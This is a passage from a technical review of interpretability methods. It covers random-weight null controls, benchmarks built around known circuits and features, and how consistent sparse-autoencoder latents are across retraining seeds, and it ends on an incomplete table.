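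The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature, so the constraint leaves plenty of room to learn. A stricter minimum of 0.95 lowers the possible cosine from 0.6 to 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. These results better support Korznikov and colleagues' more modest claim that the usual metrics cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

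They also tested feature recovery directly on artificial activations with 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents, enough to represent every feature. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types reproduced about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had latents that matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, the fourth type, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other three types found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

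On real activations, TopK's frozen baselines were again competitive with the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. But if the metrics cannot detect whether an autoencoder has found the right features, similar scores on real data do not show that TopK failed to find them.

### Algorithms in networks that cannot do the task

Methods that intervene on the network might be less likely to mislead than probes and autoencoders, which read activations. Causal abstraction, a demanding method of this kind, counts a network as implementing an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network have the same effect on the answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) tested it on indirect object identification in Pythia models.

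Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The prompt about John and Mary names John, Mary and then John again, so the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If Mary does the giving, the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on two prompts and record the activations at a middle layer.
2. Translate both sets of activations into new coordinates with a reversible function φ, the alignment map.
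3. Copy the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable from the second prompt to the first.
4. Translate back with φ⁻¹ and let the model finish.

If the interchange intervention changes the order from ABAB to ABBA, the model should switch from "Mary" to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. Researchers train φ to make this accuracy high and then measure it on new prompts.

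With a flexible, nonlinear φ, the accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This is possible because a random network's activations still identify the prompt. The map φ can learn to extract the order of the names, and φ⁻¹ can learn which activations will make the remaining random layers output the right name. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the model fails as before.

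Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under five assumptions, a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network. One assumption is that the network solves the task, so the theorem does not cover the random models, for which the evidence is purely experimental.

When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it followed the model's own performance during training. The randomised control therefore supports the linear result but undermines the nonlinear one. They see a dilemma, because networks may store some information nonlinearly and there is no principled rule for how flexible φ may be. A practical rule would be to reject any type of map that also succeeds on a random network. This would sometimes reject a correct nonlinear explanation, but in those cases the accuracy could not have supported the explanation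 anyway.

### Random circuits in a trained network

Another control for circuits leaves the network unchanged and draws random circuits from it for comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical tests of this kind, which Méloux and colleagues call the closest existing version of the practice they recommend. The tests check whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones. Published circuits from trained transformers passed to varying degrees.

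The same formula for p applies to circuits. If 3 of 99 random circuits are at least as faithful as the proposed one, p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. But this can be an easy test to pass, since a small random circuit will usually lack something the task requires. The comparison also favours the proposed circuit if it uses the prompts on which the search algorithm selected that circuit. New prompts remove this advantage. Running the same search on a random network tests instead whether the search finds a convincing circuit even where there is no mechanism to find.

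### Choosing the null

A null is the version without the learned content, against which the analyst compares the finding. Each null destroys something different:

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Architecture and input | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the network learned about single tokens | Did the later layers add anything? |
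| One random block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the finding depend on this block? |
| Random rotation of one layer's activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Does the finding appear together with the behaviour? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the probe have reached this score by fitting noise? |
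| Random directions in the autoencoder | The trained network | Did learning those directions improve the score? |

A badly chosen null can make the test useless. For example, rotating the recorded activations is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe. If R is the rotation, h the activation and w the probe's weights, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so a probe with weights Rw scores exactly as before. The same rotation would be a good test of the claim that one particular neuron detects French. Rotating the activations while the network is running will usually break its behaviour, because the later layers are still fitted to the original directions.

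A "random weights" control can be the model from before training or a network with weights redrawn to match the scale of the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that the redrawn networks resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained model did. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. An analyst who used only the untrained model as a control could mistake this difference in scale for learned structure.

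Partly trained checkpoints are especially useful when the behaviour appears at a known point in training. The largest Pythia model in Sutter and colleagues' study began to learn the task around step 3,000. The eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect long before that, so its early success could not have come from what the model later learned.

### Structure that survives a random network

A defender of these methods can reply that a positive result on a random network need not be an error. The salmon received no usable information about the photographs, but the random BERT did receive the reviews. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and show how it could work. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, most of them zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

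Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the features z are the same and just as sparse. An autoencoder that finds them in the layer's output correctly describes something that is there. However, some of the structure may also come from the architecture. In toy experiments, small random networks made their data look sparser, even when the data was Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

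The reply works only for claims about what information the activations contain. A probe can show that a layer retains sentiment, and a latent can accurately track the word "gave", whether or not the network is trained. Neither result is evidence that the network computed or learned the feature. To show that it did, researchers need to measure how much the trained network outperforms an appropriate null.

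In the place-name experiment, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. The 45% also comes from training, because the networks with random layers kept their trained embeddings and a place name's spelling does not contain the place's coordinates. So the model learned some geography, but only the gap between the trained and random layers is evidence that its layers build a map of the world.

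The reply is much weaker for causal abstraction, where the claim was that the models implement an algorithm for choosing the right name. The random Pythia models preserve the order of the names, and a flexible map can find that order, but the models cannot choose the right name without an intervention through the map.

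## Testing methods on networks whose mechanism is known

Testing a method on a random network can show that it finds mechanisms where there are none, but not how often it finds a mechanism that exists. To measure that, researchers need a network that performs a task in a way they already know. They calibrate the method by running it on this network and counting its successes and errors before relying on it for a network like GPT-2 small.

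### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a network has 200 edges, and its known circuit contains 20 of them. A circuit-discovery method returns 25 edges:

| | In the known circuit | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not returned | 5 | 170 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method found (15/20 = 0.75). The false-alarm rate is the share of edges outside the circuit that it returned (10/180 = 0.056). Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct (15/25 = 0.60). A random choice of 25 edges would have a precision of 0.10 on average.

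Precision depends on how common the true edges are, so a method that does fairly well on a small test network could return mostly wrong edges on a larger one, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If GPT-2 small had a circuit of 200 edges among its 32,491, the same two rates would produce 150 hits and about 1,794 false alarms, for a precision of 0.08.

Many methods score every edge and leave the analyst to choose a cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

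Researchers have used the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small as an answer key for testing other methods. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, checked that circuit by patching each of the model's components on 10,000 prompts. Some components outside the circuit affected the output more than some inside it. The first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the output 99.9% of the time. Scoring against the circuit would penalize a method for including this MLP, even though including it may be correct.

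### Compiling a program into weights

One way to get a reliable answer key is to write the mechanism first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

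```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the variables are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
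| frac_prevs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately. Operations on single tokens become MLPs, and a select followed by an aggregate becomes an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, in an order that respects their dependencies.
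5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

Here the first line becomes an MLP that reads the token and writes is_x. The other two lines become one attention head, which attends equally to all positions up to the current one and writes the average of is_x. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables. Since the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, the network also has an attention layer before the MLP and another MLP at the end. Neither does anything, so a method that includes either of them in the circuit has produced a false positive.

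However, compiled networks hardly resemble trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that no features share directions. Lindner and colleagues used a trained projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces features to overlap, but components that were entirely zero before compression stay zero.

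### Training a network around a circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow a given circuit. Their collection, InterpBench, has 86 small networks. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other uses a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification.

Training starts by assigning each variable V in the program H to certain components Π(V) of the network N. Let b and s be two inputs, y_b the right answer for b, and Int(M, b, s, V) the output of M on b when V takes the value it would have on s. Interchange intervention training uses two losses:

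L_IIT = Loss(Int(H, b, s, V), Int(N, b, s, Π(V)))

L_behaviour = Loss(y_b, N(b))

The first loss requires that changing a variable in the program have the same effect as changing the corresponding components in the network. The second requires the network to give the right answer without any intervention. Neither loss restricts components that don't correspond to any variable. Suppose one component should compute 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three components: 3x + 2, x and −x. For x = 5 the output is 17, and patching the first component with its value for x = 7 changes the output to 23. Both outputs are correct, so both losses are zero, even though two components outside the circuit influence the result.

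Strict interchange intervention training adds a loss for any component U that has no variable:

L_strict = Loss(y_b, Int(N, b, s, U))

In the example, patching the second component with its value from x = 7 gives 19 when the answer should still be 17, so this loss penalizes that output. Gupta and colleagues found that without strictness, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With strictness, patching any single outside component changed at most 9% of outputs in the 16 main networks, and usually none.

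They ran five discovery methods on these 16 networks. Two were versions of subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which nodes or edges it can switch off. ACDC, which patches each edge directly, did best:

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC's AUROC is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

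The middle column compares scores from randomly chosen networks, so 0.5 would mean no difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is better than both versions of subnetwork probing. Their evidence that it beats the edge version is weak, because the difference is tiny and would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs of methods they compared.

EAP's poor result may be due more to the test networks than to EAP itself. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these networks, perhaps because they had trained them until every intervention gave the right result. EAP-IG, which does not depend on the gradient at a single point, did about as well as ACDC.

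### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put one network with a known circuit beside four ordinary language models. Their benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding single variables. For the known network, which performs indirect object identification, they report AUROC over edges. For the others they had no answer key and used faithfulness:

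f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full network has f = 1. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they measure f for circuits C_k that keep a share k of the edges, and add up the deviations:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

This circuit–model distance is 0 for a perfect method. The results for indirect object identification include two ordinary models on which they could run every method:

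| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, patched activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
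| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The random scores averaged 0.44 over three seeds, though guessing should give 0.5. With one known circuit and that much noise, the gap between 0.73 and 0.78 means little.

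Exact edge patching surprisingly did worse than random on the known circuit, even though it measures the effects that EAP only approximates and was the best method on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that it tests each edge separately, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many edges at once. EAP has the same weakness but still scored 0.73, so that weakness cannot be the whole explanation.

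In the other track, researchers have no known mechanism to check results against. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when a model adds two-digit numbers. In Gemma-2 2B, no method did better than chance. The methods may have failed, or the model may add without such a variable, and researchers can't tell which from the benchmark.

### Activations with known features

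Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the networks they used have too few features. To test sparse autoencoders, researchers instead make artificial activations by adding up feature directions they choose. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses such data to study the L0 setting, which is the average number of latents active at once. Most researchers treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, trading sparsity against reconstruction.

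Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest data set has five orthogonal features, two of which are active on average. One feature, f₀, tends to occur together with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training added some of f₀ to the latents for the other four, even though the autoencoder started from the correct dictionary. When f₀ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, training added a negative amount of it to those latents.

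A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose f₀ is active in half of the cases where f₁ is, both have size 1, and only one latent may fire. If the latent outputs f₁ alone, it misses f₀ half the time, and its mean squared error is 0.5. If it outputs f₁ + 0.5f₀, it is off by 0.5 every time, but its error is only 0.25, so the wrong latent reconstructs better. Its cosine similarity with f₁ is 0.89, which would also pass the 0.7 threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues use for a match.

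In a larger data set with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features, with the same limit on active latents, had an error of 4.88. The common practice of comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Retraining with new dictionary seeds would be a poor safeguard, since the training objective rewards mixing features in the same way in every run.

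Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents as a warning sign of a badly chosen L0. It rises when many latents contain the same unwanted feature. On artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and probing accuracy peaked near the same point. Many public autoencoders have an L0 under 100. For one layer of Gemma the measure was nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend using it to rule out bad settings, not to find the best one.

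Larger artificial data sets are closer to language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has about 16,000 features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. It reproduces several known faults of autoencoders trained on language models, including good reconstruction with poor latents. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four autoencoder types on it with up to 100 active latents, TopK matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.83. BatchTopK averaged only 0.49, even though it reproduced 89% of the variance.

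Researchers can also use known features to test the metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes 35 autoencoders trained on this data and adds a perfect one, built from the true features, and three deliberately damaged ones. A metric that ranks a damaged autoencoder above the perfect one is not measuring whether an autoencoder has found the features. Reconstruction at a low L0 fails a version of this test.

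### Images with planted cues

Researchers can test attribution methods on images built so that the part a classifier should rely on is known. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects onto photographs of scenes, for example a dog into a bedroom, and labelled each image twice. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Since any object can appear in any scene, the dog should matter more to the first network than to the second. If a method gives the dog the same score in both, its score for the second network is a false positive. Some methods produced more of these false positives than others.

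The comparison sensibly relies only on relative importance, since a network trained on scenes may still react slightly to the dog, for instance because it covers part of the bed. The correct score for the dog therefore need not be zero. Yona and Greenfeld's images of an espresso next to a baboon follow the same idea.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a fault by training classifiers on data in which the background predicted the label. The attribution methods they tested picked out the background. But participants in a user study failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. A method can therefore often reveal a planted cue without helping its users, who don't know what to look for.

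### Whether the results carry over

Tests on constructed networks are useful only if methods that work on them also work on ordinary networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so researchers cannot check directly whether results carry over. Bayat Makou and colleagues list this among the open concerns about synthetic benchmarks.

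InterpBench's networks resemble ordinary networks more than Tracr's do. For the program that counts "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one matrix with that of a normally trained network. The KL divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network. ACDC usually found circuits more easily in the Tracr networks, so scores on compiled networks probably overstate how well a method works.

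A trained network may also bypass the circuit it was meant to learn. The original strict training patched one component outside the circuit at a time, so it would miss two components that back each other up. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues patched a random half of the outside components together in the networks they added later.

Other ablations give more reason for doubt. In the original version of the counting network, replacing every component outside the circuit with its average left none of the answers within 0.05 of the correct fraction. On the classification tasks, accuracy after this ablation ranged from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues think that replacing so many components at once pushes the network into states it never normally reaches. A low score on this network would be hard to blame on the method, because either the true circuit fails a standard faithfulness test,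 as their explanation implies, or the circuit in the answer key is incomplete.

InterpBench describes its networks as a worst case, meaning that methods which fail on them will not give faithful results on the largest language models either. EAP is at least close to a counterexample. It came last on the 16 InterpBench networks but was among the better methods on the ordinary models tested by Mueller and colleagues, with a CMD of 0.01 for indirect object identification on Llama-3.1 8B. Small gradients seem to have caused its poor result on InterpBench, and they may be peculiar to networks trained in this way.

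Mueller and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of whether rankings carry over. These are the Spearman correlations between the columns of their results above, leaving out the random scores:

| Rankings compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

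The methods rank almost identically on the two ordinary models if we leave out exact patching, which may have had too few examples. Their ranking on the known circuit predicts either of these rankings only moderately well. Ten methods are too few for firm conclusions, and the columns differ in what they measure. AUROC rewards finding every edge of the circuit, while CMD rewards reproducing the behaviour and favours methods that use the same kind of ablation as the evaluation. This probably explains why EAP with average activations does well on the known circuit and much worse on GPT-2 small. The only finding that holds in all three columns is that EAP-IG with steps between activations comes first or within 0.01 of first.

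Methods may also adapt to benchmarks as more people compete on them. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, which guards against tuning to particular prompts but not to particular networks. In a 2025 competition on their benchmark, the most effective circuit methods combined several scores or filtered out components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried taking the average, minimum or maximum of different methods' scores for each edge. Taking the minimum builds triangulation into the method by keeping only edges that every method rates highly, but it doesn't remove errors that all the methods share.

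Nonlinear maps brought large gains in the track for single variables. These gains need a randomised control before they count as progress, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores with nonlinear maps on networks that could not do the task.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a model to find circuits by giving it known ones as examples. Such a model could easily learn patterns specific to the training procedure that produced those examples. The benchmark holds out 16 cases and keeps related cases on the same side of the split, which tests whether the model can handle new programs. Success on the held-out networks would still not show that the model works on GPT-2 small, because they were built in a similar way to the training examples.

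## Sparse autoencoders retrained with a different seed

Researchers don't have a list of the true features of a network like GPT-2 small to check an autoencoder against. They can instead train a second autoencoder on the same activations, using a different seed for the dictionary, and see whether it finds the same latents.

### How many latents come back

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. They then paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once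 by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were shared. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given autoencoder still had no match in any of the other eight.

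Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use its label to predict its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The algorithm paired it with a latent that responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the network has no such feature.

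The overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more latents active at once, and it increased with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

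### A more favourable measurement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that this is too pessimistic. They measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n latents each and decoder directions aᵢ and a′ⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′_π(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′_π(i)‖)

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. This is the average cosine similarity under the best pairing, ignoring signs. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

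| Study | Network | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine, one-to-one | 0.80 |
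| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |

The average similarity can be 0.80 even if fewer than 80% of the latents reappear. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Unrelated latents also contribute to the average, because even the nearest random direction would have a cosine of about 0.14.

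The encoder requirement can matter even more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied two rules to the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Switching between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour pairing made little difference in the experiments of either Paulo and Belrose or Gerasimov and colleagues.

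Song and colleagues' autoencoders were probably also more consistent in fact, because they had smaller dictionaries and used the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC of the many tried. Their score of 0.80 shows what tuning for consistency can achieve, so researchers who choose settings for other reasons should expect a lower score.

The choice of settings may also explain why the studies rank architectures differently. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Many ReLU latents in Song and colleagues' runs were rarely active and contributed little to the average. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two at similar sparsity and found ReLU far more stable.

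Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity k if no two different lists of latent values, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation. Song and colleagues use a theorem which implies that two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both satisfy this condition and both exactly reproduce a suitable set of examples with k latents active at a time.

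For a dictionary of n latents with k active, that set contains k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. Song and colleagues' smallest experiment had 16 latents with three active, so the set contains 940,800 examples, of which they used 50,000. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the set contains about 10³⁶³ examples. The theorem shows that a large dictionary can in principle be unique, but it cannot guarantee this for any dictionary trained on real data.

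### Reappearance probability

A comparison of two dictionaries gives only a yes or no for each latent. To get a probability, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, using one as the anchor and looking for its latents in the other 95. If eᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i in the anchor and eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ that of latent j in autoencoder k, the estimated reappearance probability is

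p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

The bracket equals 1 if autoencoder k contains a close enough latent and 0 otherwise. With N = 95, the standard error of p̂ᵢ is at most about 0.05.

The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About half were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and 8–10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. (Two tables in the paper give slightly different shares for this setup.) With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

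Gerasimov and colleagues tested which latents matter by switching off random groups of stable or unstable latents. They measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when they put that reconstruction back into the model. Stable latents are active more often, on 0.44% of tokens against 0.18%, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. By these averages, they removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group, yet switching off unstable latents did much less damage by both measures.

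Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. A language model labelled one unstable latent as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a stable one as the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

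A finding based on one stable latent is therefore fairly likely to hold with a different seed. But the masking experiment does not show that unstable latents are meaningless, because it measured average damage. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand can contribute little to that average even if it is essential on that token.

### Different axes for one plane

An unstable latent can also be one of several equally good ways to describe the same activity. Suppose part of a network's activity lies in a plane, and one autoencoder covers the plane with three latents, a₁, a₂ and a₃, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another covers it with b₁, b₂ and b₃, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Latents cannot be negative, but each set of three can still produce every point in the plane:

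| Point | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a₁ | b₁ + b₃ |
| (0.5, 0.87) | a₁ + a₂ | b₁ |
| (0, 1) | 0.58a₁ + 1.15a₂ | 1.15b₁ + 0.58b₂ |

Every latent in one dictionary is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries share no latents, even though they cover the same plane. If the activity has no preferred direction, neither dictionary is better, and which one training finds depends on the seed. If most of the activity lay along a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first dictionary would need fewer active latents, so training should be more likely to find it. Each b points exactly opposite to one of the a's, and PW-MCC ignores signs, so it gives this pair a perfect score of 1 although opposite latents respond to opposite activations.

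To test for shared subspaces in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues took the directions of the unstable latents from one dictionary, found the r dimensions that best describe them, and asked how well these describe the unstable latents of another:

‖P_a X_s‖² / ‖X_s‖²

X_s holds the directions from dictionary s, and P_a projects them onto the r dimensions from dictionary a. The dimensions from one seed described another seed's unstable latents almost as well as that seed's own dimensions did.

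However, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively used about 450–500 of the 768 dimensions, against about 620 for the stable ones. A random 450-dimensional subspace contains 59% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap is guaranteed. A classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions provides better evidence. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.67–0.73, depending on the cutoff for "unstable", and it did nearly as well on a dictionary from another seed. Labelling every latent unstable would give an F1 score under about 0.2.

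Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This confirms that crowding features into a small subspace can make latents unstable, though they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

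Even here, rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation. A match at 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46° on either side, which covers about a quarter of the circle. If the other dictionaries had many latents spread around the plane, almost any direction in it would have a match. A match rate of one in four suggests that the learned latents bunched together or pointed partly out of the plane.

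The artificial data contained enough information to find most of the lost features more accurately. When only one unstable latent was active, Gerasimov and colleagues added its contribution back to the reconstruction error. These sums clustered around the true features, and using the cluster centres as new directions brought the dictionary closer to those features. The method requires knowing the number of features in advance, so it does not carry over to GPT-2. But it shows that a feature can change with the seed because the autoencoder fails to extract it, even when the data would allow it.

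### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of the dictionary is as arbitrary as the seed. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that latents change with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose add that a second autoencoder, trained on the latents of the first, can split them into more specific ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued that autoencoders do not find the canonical features many researchers had hoped for, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further.

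A larger dictionary sometimes keeps a smaller one's features instead of splitting them. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents on the image model CLIP. With the paper's own training method, a golden retriever latent in the small dictionary corresponded to six latents in the large one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. With ReLU and TopK, the large dictionaries kept nearly the same general latent, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. Whether "golden retriever" looks like a basic feature therefore depends on both dictionary size and training method.

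Size also affects stability less regularly than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. These are the shares of unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found with TopK:

| Network and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% | 16% | 9% |
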